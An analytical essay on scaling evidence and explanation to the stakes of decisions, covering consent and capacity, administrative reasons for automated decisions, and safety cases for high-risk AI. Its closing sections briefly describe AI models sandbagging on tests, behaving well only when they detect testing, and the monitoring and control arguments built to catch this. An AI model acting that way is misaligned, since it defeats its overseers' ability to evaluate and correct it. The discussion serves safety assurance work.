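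Some defenders of the scale answer the objection by accepting the asymmetry as odd but tolerable. Brock argued that consenting and refusing involve different reasoning, so a patient might be able to do one and not the other. Others say a risky refusal only gives doctors more reason to check a patient's capacity.

den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, concedes that a finding of incompetence must apply to both answers. If a patient is not competent to refuse a treatment, someone else must give consent even if the patient later agrees to it. But a choice that includes a very dangerous option may still require more competence than one that does not. A patient might be free to choose among three reasonable treatments but not once a fourth, much more harmful option is added.

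It seems most workable to keep the required ability fixed and ask for better evidence of it when more is at stake. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that a patient has capacity. If honouring an incompetent refusal would be nine times as bad as overriding a competent one, the doctor needs to be 90% sure to honour a refusal. If the two possible mistakes about a consent are equally bad, 50% is enough. The doctor would therefore accept this patient's consent but not yet the refusal. In practice, the doctor still treats consent and refusal differently, but the difference now comes from uncertainty about one fact, whether the patient has capacity, and the obvious next step is to assess the patient more carefully.

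Some clinicians raise the threshold for capacity when a decision carries more risk. *Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022), based on interviews with psychiatrists in three jurisdictions, describes a woman with anorexia and a swallowing problem. An assessor first found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A psychiatrist found that she had capacity after a therapist concluded that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, though other support may also have helped. If an AI system supplied the risk estimate in such a case, an error could lead clinicians to take away a patient's right to decide.

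Hospitals could easily create a similar asymmetry by asking doctors for written reasons only when they reject an AI system's recommendation. Accepting it would then always be less work, even when it was the more dangerous choice. It would be better to require reasons for every serious decision, whether the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation.

### Whether longer disclosure helps

A duty to disclose more when more is at stake could simply produce longer forms. The UK Supreme Court warned that "bombarding the patient with technical information" would not satisfy the duty, and nor would routinely collecting a signature. Researchers have tested the effect of length on consent forms for medical studies:

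| Trial | Participants | Forms compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment study, 2017 | 4,229 people at 154 sites | 5,927 or 1,821 words | 82% and 80.2% understood random assignment |
| Hypothetical stroke study, 2026 | 334 US adults | 7,080, 3,941 or 1,376 words | 65.7%, 79.3% and 69.3% of answers correct |

*A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned whole clinics in an HIV study to use one form or the other. It found no significant difference in patients' overall understanding or satisfaction, although the standard form was more than three times as long. The patients were deciding whether to join a real trial. Staff also discussed the study with them, for an hour or more at nearly half the sites, which may have made the forms matter less.

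In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) tested consent forms without any accompanying conversation. Participants read one of three forms online, then answered 14 questions without being able to look back. The longest form, which a drug company had used in an actual trial, was written at just below an 11th-grade level, and the two shorter ones were below a sixth-grade level. Readers of the middle form did better than readers of the longest, but the simpler writing, better layout or reduced length could explain this. Comparing the two simpler forms gives better evidence about length, and readers of the longer one did better. More readers of the three-page form also wanted further information about the study's procedures.

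About 93% of people who read the longest form felt well informed, but on average they got a third of the answers wrong. Asking patients whether they understood is therefore a poor way to check a disclosure. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* (2012), which tested its forms in a real genetic study, also supports keeping forms short. Its short form compared well with the standard one on almost every measure, including what participants remembered.

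Patients facing a serious decision need the few facts relevant to their choice, in plain words, with enough detail to answer their likely questions. These trials provide little evidence that they need a longer document, though none of the trials tested a disclosure about AI.

### What to tell patients about AI

*Canterbury* and *Montgomery* concern the risks of treatment, not AI, and their test does not require a doctor to mention every piece of software. The UK Supreme Court said that considering which investigations and treatments are possible is a matter of professional skill, and a court might view the choice of a diagnostic program in the same way. But the case for disclosure is much stronger if relying on the program changes the patient's risk, or if the patient could reasonably ask for a different kind of check.

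Few patients would attach significance to a program that helps schedule appointments. If a program marks suspicious areas on a scan and a radiologist then reads the whole scan independently, the program's use probably matters little unless the two disagree. If the program alone decides that a patient does not need a biopsy, a reasonable patient would want to know, because a missed cancer could be fatal and a human could still look at the scan. The risk classes for medical software are a useful starting point, but materiality also depends on the patient and on how the clinic uses the product.

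Overall accuracy is often the wrong figure to give. Suppose 5% of patients referred for a scan have cancer, and a program correctly clears 90% of those without it. The program detects 98% of cancers in most patients, but only 80% in patients with an unusual anatomy. Its accuracy is about 90% in both groups. But a patient it clears has about a 1 in 860 chance of having cancer in the first group and about a 1 in 87 chance in the second. A patient in the second group might well want another test, but would have no reason to ask for one if told only that the program is 90% accurate.

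Montgomery's care included a similar problem with ultrasound, a much older technology. McLellan would have offered her a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms, but her ultrasound-based estimate was 3.9. Such estimates can be wrong by 10% either way, so the true weight could have been about 3.5 to 4.3 kilograms. McLellan left out the margin of error because including it would have meant offering the operation to nearly all diabetic women. She had also estimated the weight for a date five days before the planned birth. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. An estimate's margin of error is material when the estimate is this close to the point where the advice would change.

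For a serious decision, a clinician should be ready to tell the patient what the AI contributed, how often it is wrong for similar patients and in which direction, whether anyone has checked the result independently, and what other checks are available. If nobody has measured the error rate for similar patients, that also matters to the patient's decision. Knowing how the model works internally will seldom help a patient choose.

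Recent American laws mostly require something simpler, which is telling patients that AI is being used. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health providers' messages about a patient's clinical information to say if generative AI produced them and to explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. In Texas, SB 1188 has since September 2025 required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, extends disclosure to AI used in health care services and treatment. The provider must tell the patient by the day the service begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance that also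 advises telling patients when AI directly affects their care.

These rules apply because a provider used AI, and the duty does not grow with the harm an error could cause. A clinic can comply with the Texas laws without disclosing an error rate. Nobody has to judge what is material under such a rule, so a clinic can't decide that its use of AI is too minor to disclose. But patients will see the same notice for trivial and dangerous uses, and may stop paying attention to it. California's exemption for human review makes sense only if the review is careful.

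### Where consent is a poor model

Informed consent depends on having a choice. The D.C. Circuit derived the duty to disclose from the patient's right to decide what happens to their own body. A worker has no comparable right to decline an agency's decision to end their disability benefit. An emergency patient also cannot, in practice, opt out of the program their hospital uses to decide who sees a doctor first. Telling these people the AI's error rate may help them object, but it does not let them avoid the risk. An agency has not obtained meaningful consent if claimants must either sign a form accepting the use of AI or receive no benefits.

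Even patients with a real choice have usually not checked what their doctor told them. The D.C. Circuit described patients' dependence on doctors for information as "well-nigh abject". Canterbury's mother asked the right question but could not check the answer. A patient who hears that a program misses 2% of cancers may understand the figure without knowing whether it is true.

The threat of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to be honest, but patients can sue only after something has gone wrong. Under *Canterbury*, a doctor who hides a risk faces no legal consequence if the risk never materializes. If a program misses a cancer, the patient may never learn that the clinic used a program. Informed consent can help decide what a person should hear before a serious choice, but someone with access to the test results still has to check that the information is accurate.

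## Reasons owed to people affected by public and automated decisions

Even when people cannot refuse an official decision, administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, may entitle them to reasons for it. Canadian courts require those reasons to reflect what the person stands to lose. European rules on automated decisions mainly set a threshold and give everyone above it much the same rights.

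### Baker and Vavilov

Mavis Baker came to Canada from Jamaica as a visitor in 1981 and stayed for 11 years without permission, employed as a live-in domestic worker. She had four children there and became seriously mentally ill after the last was born. When the government ordered her to leave, she asked to apply for permanent residence from inside the country on humanitarian grounds. An immigration officer refused in a letter that gave no reasons. Her lawyer asked for the reasons and received another officer's notes, which complained about her illness, the number of her children and the likely cost to the welfare system.

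In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada listed five factors that determine how much procedure an official owes, including how important the decision is to the person affected. The greater the impact, the stricter the protections must be. The Court also held that fairness sometimes requires written reasons, particularly when the decision matters greatly to that person. It accepted an immigration officer's notes as the reasons for refusing Baker's application to seek permanent residence from within Canada. It then overturned the refusal because the notes gave a reasonable observer grounds to suspect bias and showed that the officer had dismissed her children's interests. If an officer today asked a language model to turn such notes into a polite letter, the letter might discuss the children convincingly and conceal the signs of bias. An agency that uses AI to draft its reasons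 should therefore keep whatever the official wrote or read beforehand.

*Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) took the principle from *Baker*, which was mostly about procedure, and applied it to the content of reasons. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies who were living under false identities. Canada gives citizenship to almost everyone born there, but not to the children of diplomats or of certain other employees of foreign governments. The registrar of citizenship cancelled Vavilov's certificate after deciding that this exception covered spies. Vavilov had argued that it covered only people with diplomatic immunity, which his parents never had. The registrar's reasons did not address this argument, and the Supreme Court held the decision unreasonable.

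Paragraph 133 of the judgment says that when a decision severely affects someone's rights and interests, "the reasons provided to that individual must reflect the stakes". If the consequences are particularly harsh, the decision-maker must explain why the decision best reflects what the legislature intended. Such consequences include threats to a person's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood, so this duty would apply to ending the disability benefit of someone with no other income.

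In Canadian law, therefore, higher stakes can create a duty to give reasons and increase what the reasons must contain, but they do not raise the standard of proof. An agency could be confident enough to end a benefit and still lose in court because its letter did not justify the decision. The Court also said that reasons do not have to be perfect and that officials need not answer every argument.

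### What better reasons contain

Under *Vavilov*, reasons should address the person's main arguments and let a reader follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. Both standards apply well to automated decisions.

Suppose an agency's model gives a worker an 86% probability of recovery, and the agency writes to her that the main factors were the time since her last specialist appointment, her diagnosis and her age. She had already told the agency that she stopped seeing the specialist because the clinic closed. The notice lists the factors accurately but doesn't address her explanation, so she can't tell whether anyone read it.

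A better notice would say that the agency accepts her account of the clinic and has given the missed appointments no weight. It would explain that a doctor who examined her in March found she could sit for six hours, that her job requires five, and that the letter from her own doctor does not mention sitting. It would also acknowledge that she will lose her main income, and give the date by which she can ask for payments to continue during an appeal. This notice might be no longer than a full list of the model's factors and weights, but she would learn from it that a new letter from her doctor about how long she can sit might change the result.

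To write the better notice, someone has to ask the worker for her side before deciding, and then check whether the model's result still holds without the missed appointments. If the probability drops to 70%, below the agency's threshold, the agency should keep paying her.

### Canada's directive

Canadian federal departments must also follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that it applies to systems that support a decision as well as those that make one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that it may extend to AI agents that delegate tasks or make transactions. The government revised the directive in 2025, and departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

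The table shows how the main duties change with the impact level a department gets from its questionnaire. The rows on explanation, human involvement and approval follow the draft revision in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The row on peer review follows the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which uses the newer numbering.

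| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A general account of the system, published online | The general account, plus an individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two independent reports |
| Human decision | The system may decide alone, but staff can override it | Same as Level I | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
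| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The directive's duty to explain individual decisions begins at Level II, for moderate decisions, and is no greater for irreversible ones at Level IV. Higher levels do require more scrutiny of a system before launch and more human involvement in each decision. In the earlier example, a system with 90 risk points dropped from Level III to Level II because the department had good safeguards. People refused by that system would get the same kind of explanation as before, but a human would no longer have to make the final decision.

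The directive requires the individual explanation to give the reason or justification for the decision, the principal factors behind the system's output (such as scores or weights), and how officers used that output. It does not require the department to answer the person's arguments. The directive applies in addition to other legal duties, so a department could comply with it fully and still fail the test in *Vavilov*.

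A department owes an individual an explanation when it denies a benefit or service or takes regulatory action. This wording also leaves a gap, because someone whose benefit is $200 a month too low has not clearly been denied anything, but may lose more over a year than someone refused a single payment.

Departments can use Level I systems to refuse people without explaining each refusal. Employment and Social Development Canada had a second model for sorting employment-insurance recalculations, which could close a file without direct human involvement. Under the rules at the time, the department did not have to tell claimants about the model and only had to publish a general explanation. The 2024 draft adds a plain-language notice at every level, so people would at least know that a system was involved.

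Peer reviewers start by checking the department's questionnaire answers and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should not continue until the department has addressed them. This check is useful because all the other duties depend on the impact level. But the department chooses the reviewer, may pay for the review and can publish a summary instead of the full report. It can also reject the recommendations if it gives its reasons.

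### What the UK and the EU require

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, treats impact and urgency as separate considerations. Its guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute, covers decisions ranging from life-or-death medical choices to directing airport passengers to a ticket counter. When the impact is high, people often need to know whether the system is safe and treats them fairly, and what the result means for them. When they have to act quickly, the explanation should start with the consequences and the system's reliability. The guidance says there is no fixed rule and tells organisations to judge each case. Stakes therefore affect what to explain as well as how much. This makes sense because a patient in an emergency needs a short answer about reliability and can ask for the full reasoning later.

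In the UK, people's legal rights over automated decisions depend on whether the decision is significant. The law used to prohibit most significant decisions made entirely by automated systems, but since 5 February 2026 it has mostly permitted them with safeguards. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The safeguards include telling people about the decision, hearing their objections and letting them ask for a human to review it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* counts setting someone's benefit or automatically refusing them credit as significant, but usually not recommending a video. The same list of safeguards applies to all significant decisions, whether the person affected loses a credit card or their livelihood.

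The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) keeps an earlier prohibition on organisations making significant decisions about people by automated means alone. Article 22 permits such decisions only when the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them or a law allows them. Article 15 entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people are owed when a decision about them is automated in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the company had used and how the data led to the result. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that a complex description of an algorithm is not enough. The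 Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

A €10 phone contract therefore qualified for the same right as a mortgage would. The threshold for this right is quite low, and Article 15 does not explicitly require a deeper explanation when a refusal has graver effects. Human oversight is more flexible. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions use personal data, advised in May 2026 that oversight should be proportionate to risk, with more formal and robust procedures for high-risk decisions.

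The British and European rules on automated decisions stop applying once a human is meaningfully involved. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from human intervention, which is a review afterwards. If an official ends a worker's benefit after carefully considering a model's recommendation, the worker doesn't get the rights that apply to automated decisions, even though the loss is just as large and the model may have influenced the decision just as much. The Canadian directive avoids this gap by requiring both a human decision and an explanation.

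The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. Article 86 covers decisions that rely on the output of most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those used in hiring, credit and public benefits, even when a human makes the decision. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also depends on high stakes, but the explanation it requires does not become more detailed as the stakes rise.

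Article 86 begins to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025). In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a delay to significant duties for high-risk systems, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so its date appears to be unchanged. But an organisation might argue that nobody can use the right until the rules for classifying high-risk systems also apply.

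### Who should have to support an inference

A right to reasons does little for people who then have to disprove those reasons themselves. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that an institution that relies on an inference about someone should bear the burden of supporting it. In their example, an employer's model accurately predicts how long employees stay. The employer takes an applicant's low score as a sign that they lack diligence, and rejects them. The model's accuracy supports a claim about employees in general, but the employer still has to show that the prediction suits this applicant, that leaving early is related to diligence, and that the result justifies a rejection.

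The same problem could distort a benefits decision. Suppose a model selects 1,000 workers who it predicts will stop claiming within a year, and 900 of them do. Of those, 600 stop because they have recovered, and the other 300 die, move abroad or give up on the paperwork. The model's predictions about who will stop claiming are 90% accurate, but the evidence supports only a 60% probability of recovery. An agency that treated the 90% as the probability of recovery would end benefits when the supported probability was far below its own threshold of 0.83.

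If the agency records only when payments stopped, collecting more of the same records will not help, because they would look the same whether most of these workers had recovered or most had given up. The agency needs a different kind of evidence, such as medical examinations of a sample. Mukundan and colleagues make the more general point that when two explanations predict exactly the same observations, no one can tell from those observations which is true.

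They base the duty on *Puttaswamy* (2017), in which the Supreme Court of India recognised privacy as a fundamental right connected to dignity and autonomy. The judgment concerned collecting information, and they propose extending it to conclusions drawn from that information. There is also a practical argument for the duty that does not depend on Indian law. The institution chose the model, has its data and can test it, whereas an applicant cannot prove that they are diligent by nature.

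A worker could still have to provide evidence of a disability, as the law required of Eldridge, so this would not reverse the burden of proof in the whole case. But if the agency answers with a score, it should have to show that the score measures recovery. The same requirement applies to human judgement. Mukundan and colleagues say that an employer who replaces the model with interviews would need to show that the interviews measure the right quality.

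The proposal also lets an institution use a weaker inference for a more limited purpose. An agency could reasonably use a model that predicts who will stop claiming to help decide whom to contact about paperwork problems, but it should not use that model to decide who has recovered.

### The right to be an exception

Even a well-supported rule will be wrong for some people. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that a decision-maker should not assume that a generally accurate rule fits the person concerned. Before inflicting harm, the decision-maker should take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and should take more care when the risk of harm is higher. A quick look is enough if the risk is low, but if it is high, the decision-maker should start by presuming that the person is an exception.

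The relevant questions are how far the rule takes account of the individual's circumstances, how uncertain its prediction is, and how much harm the decision could do. Adding information about a person makes the prediction more individual but can also make it much less certain. Suppose an agency has records of 10,000 past claims by workers and compares each new claimant with the workers who gave the same answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. If the answers are evenly spread, five questions leave about 312 matching cases and ten questions leave only about ten. If 85% of the matching workers recovered, the margin of error is around 4 percentage points with 312 cases but more than 20 with ten.

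Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Cen and Raghavan imagine a model that predicts at birth whether someone will commit murder. Even if the model used every fact available at the time, its prediction would not justify confining a newborn for life, because too much of what matters has not happened yet.

A person could invoke this right without proving that the decision was a mistake, which makes it useful when mistakes cannot be detected. For example, someone denied bail has no way to prove that they would have returned for trial, because the court did not release them, but they can show that the judge relied on a score without considering whether it suited their case.

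The weakest part of the argument is the advice to choose the less harmful option when uncertainty is too high. This works if one option is clearly safer, but when a child may be in danger at home, both removing the child and doing nothing could cause grave harm, so a presumption against harmful action does not settle which to choose. The right is more convincing as a demand for evidence about the individual than as a rule about what to do when that evidence is missing.

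Letting officials depart from a rule also makes decisions less consistent. US legislators introduced mandatory sentences partly to make punishments fairer and more predictable, and discretion gives officials' prejudices more influence, as Baker's case shows. An official who treats someone as an exception should therefore record why, so that a reviewer can check whether other people in the same circumstances were treated the same way.

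### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Writing individual reasons takes staff time. Suppose an agency makes 300,000 decisions a year, refuses 5% of applicants and spends half an hour on the reasons for each refusal. Half an hour is the upper estimate a former assessor gave in the Idaho case. The agency would need 7,500 hours a year, or the work of four or five people. Explaining every decision this way would take about 90 people. The time required is a good argument for limiting detailed reasons to decisions that hurt someone, as the Canadian directive does, but a weak argument against giving them at all.

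Some models may be too complicated to explain. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* says that debates about what the law requires overlook the technical difficulty of explaining a model's output. An agency can use the medical evidence to justify a refusal without describing the inside of a neural network. But if the agency can't tell which factors affected the model's output, it can't rule out an improper one, and it should not use that model to refuse people.

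Companies also object that explanations reveal trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice ruled that trade secrecy does not automatically override a person's right to an explanation. The company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two interests. Rödl & Partner's *France* describes this balance as delicate. The compromise is sensible for a serious case, but it helps much less with a €10 phone contract, because few people would go to court over one.

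Gaming is a more serious concern in fraud detection. If an agency announced that it investigates every claim above $5,000, dishonest claimants would ask for $4,990. The agency can reasonably keep that figure from the public while showing it to an auditor. But once it accuses someone, it should show them the evidence, such as wage records from an employer they did not mention. Seeing those records does not help an honest person cheat, and someone who hasn't seen them can't point out that the records belong to another person with the same name.

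The risk of gaming also depends on which factor is disclosed. A claimant can change the wording on a form more easily than the result of an independent medical examination. If disclosing the main factors would make a decision unreliable, those factors were probably too weak to support a serious refusal.

### What people receive in practice

There is little evidence about how good these explanations usually are. A 2023 consultation document from the Government of Canada found that the directive had required a "meaningful" explanation without giving criteria for what counted as meaningful. The later texts list the required contents, so a reviewer can now at least see whether something is missing. Departments have published few impact assessments, and these describe what the departments planned to tell people rather than the letters they sent.

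European regulators have punished some clear failures in automated decision-making. In 2025, according to Clyde & Co, the Hamburg data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically rejected credit card applications and did not give adequate reasons to customers who asked. In 2026, Uber received a fine of €824,990,000 over automated decisions to deactivate drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low ratings. According to Dastra, a privacy software company, no human had genuinely intervened in those decisions. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's global turnover, a little under half the legal maximum.

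Neither case shows how often ordinary explanations are inadequate, because regulators investigate only a small number of organisations and many people never ask for reasons. Canada's 2024 draft would provide better data by requiring departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and every human override of the system, and Treasury Board officials to publish a yearly summary of their reports. Override rates will need careful reading, because if officers accept 99% of a system's recommendations, the system may be very accurate or the officers may have stopped checking. An agency could find out which by slipping cases with known errors into the officers' work and counting how many they catch.

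## Graded evidence and safety cases for severe harm

If a system's failure could kill people, the developer has to show in advance that serious failures will be rare, not just explain each decision afterwards. Safety engineers have long based the evidence they require on how bad a failure could be, and some of their standards attach a number to each level.

### Levels of evidence

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure rises too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of acceptable failure rates. Some systems act only in an emergency, or "on demand", and others work continuously. The last column gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that an on-demand system just meets its level.

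| Level | Chance of failing on demand | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour of continuous use | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 30,000 |

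Engineers derive the level from a risk assessment. Suppose the pressure in a reactor becomes dangerous once a year, and the operator will accept at most one explosion in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may fail no more than once in 5,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. If the reactor stood next to a town and the operator accepted at most one explosion in 50,000 years, the system would need SIL 4.

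Higher levels also call for more independent review. An independent person can assess a SIL 1 system, but a SIL 4 system needs an independent organisation.

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Their software standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure and lists objectives the developer must meet for each level, but it sets no failure rate for software. Level D software, whose failure would have minor effects, has 26 objectives, two of which must be checked independently, by someone who did not do the work. Level B, for hazardous failures, has 69 objectives, with 18 checked independently. Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71 objectives, with 30 checked independently.

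Moving from Level B to Level A therefore adds few objectives but requires independent checks on many more of them. A standard for AI decisions could do the same for the highest-stakes decisions, where having a second person test the existing justification may add more than making it longer.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares SILs with the capability levels that AI companies use to decide which safeguards a model needs. SILs are usually based on industry standards, whereas each AI company has set its own levels under voluntary commitments. The comparison is also limited because engineers have long had reservations about SILs.

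### The FDA's approach to AI models

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question the model will help to answer and the model's exact role. It then rates the risk by how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Higher risk calls for more rigorous testing and more detailed documentation.

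In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and the company wants to use a model alone to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for monitoring. The model's risk is high because nothing else informs the decision and a mistake could be fatal. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of medicine. A wrong volume could also harm patients, but the factory separately measures a sample of vials before release. The model therefore has less influence, so its risk is medium.

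If the evidence for a model is too weak, the company can collect more, add controls, change the model or abandon the proposed use. It can also reduce the model's influence by basing decisions partly on other evidence. A benefits agency that can't show its model is accurate enough could require a medical examination in every case, but this reduces the model's influence only if the examination's findings can change the outcome.

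### Why testing runs out

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or more than eight years at 1,000 a day. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total. Wald's test needed far less evidence because it chose between two hypotheses about a single case.

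Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the 3/n rule, showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli argued that developers could not avoid this problem, as they had hoped to, by having several teams write the same program separately. One version can make up for another's errors only if the versions rarely fail together, and in their view, confirming this would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

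Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing, with nothing else known about it, has only about a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. They also considered the developer's methods, experience with similar products and mathematical proof. These can add confidence, but not enough to establish ultrahigh dependability.

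The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways during limited use by staff, which tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the behaviour and added safeguards, but acknowledged that test conditions "will never perfectly match" real ones. A model might also perform worse on purpose when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. More trials of the same kind would not correct either problem. A substantially retrained model also needs new trials.

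Testing is enough for many decisions. An email service can easily run 3,000 trials of its filter, and if the filter fails more often than the tests suggested, users can recover their messages. When a failure could cause severe harm, a developer usually needs to combine tests with other evidence and explain why the combination is sufficient.

### How a safety case works

In a safety case, the developer makes a claim about a system in a particular setting, presents evidence for it, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to fields such as car manufacturing, health care and high-rise buildings.

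Suppose a company like PocketOS wants an AI agent to carry out 10,000 tasks a year in a test environment, and will accept one permanent loss of live data in 100 years. The company claims that the chance of such a loss is below one in a million per task. Testing this directly would take three million tasks without such a loss.

The company can instead argue that data are lost permanently only if the agent deletes them and the company then fails to restore them. If the agent completes 3,000 test tasks without deleting live data, the chance of a deletion is probably below one in 1,000. If 3,000 practice restorations also succeed, the chance that a restoration fails is probably below one in 1,000 too. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in a million after only 6,000 trials. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the company can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

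Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that in one of every 20 cases where the agent deletes the live data, the same command also destroys the backups. The chance of a permanent loss could then be about one in 20,000 per task, or one loss every two years rather than every 100. The conclusion could therefore be wrong by a factor of 50 even if all the trials were accurate.

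A fact or possibility that would make part of the case fail is called a defeater. It may show that a claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that sound evidence does not support the conclusion. The company's reviewers might find these:

| Part of the case | Evidence | Possible defeater | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely deletes live data | 3,000 clean test tasks | The tests did not include a faulty login credential | Add faults like those in real work |
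| The agent's login does not reach live data | A list of its permissions | Another file contains a more powerful key | Limit what every key can do |
| The company can restore the data | 3,000 practice restorations | Deleting the data also deletes the backups | Keep a copy in a separate account with another host |
| The case still applies | A record of the current set-up | The host changes how deletion works | Review the case after every such change |

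An agent's written assurance that it would never delete live data is weak evidence that the data is safe, because the agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what produces its actions. A separate backup is stronger evidence because it protects the data whatever the agent's reasons are.

The company may also decide that a defeater does not matter. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends writing down the reasons for the decision, its assumptions and how serious the effect would be if it were wrong. If the company dismisses the possibility of a stray key because its engineers never save keys in files, a reviewer can search the files to check this.

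Feakins and colleagues describe the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement was worth. A named person or organisation must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The principle is harder to apply to a small chance of human extinction, because almost no cost would seem excessive compared with the loss.

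### Three arguments for advanced AI

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Clymer and colleagues (2024) set out four forms of safety argument. Most published arguments for such models take one of the first three forms. The fourth is that developers could eventually rely on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers.

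In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model could not cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. The UK's AI Security Institute published a template in 2024 for making this argument about cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent them, and argues that a model that fails the tasks would provide little help in a real attack. This form of argument is relatively easy to test but becomes invalid as models improve, so the developer needs to state which test results would invalidate it.

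Developers of a capable model can argue that safeguards, such as restrictions and monitoring, would prevent the harm. In 2025 researchers including some at the Institute published a sketch of such a case for an AI agent used inside a company. Testers make the model act as if it wanted to cause harm, and the developer measures whether the safeguards stop it. The result depends on the testers trying as hard and as skilfully as a harmful model would.

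A trustworthiness argument claims that the model would not cause harm even though it could. It is probably the hardest to support, because a model that does well in tests may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of parts of a safety case for more dangerous models, based on examining a model's internal workings, on monitoring and restricting it, and on analysing what its training rewarded. None was a finished case for a real model.

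### A published case and its reviewers

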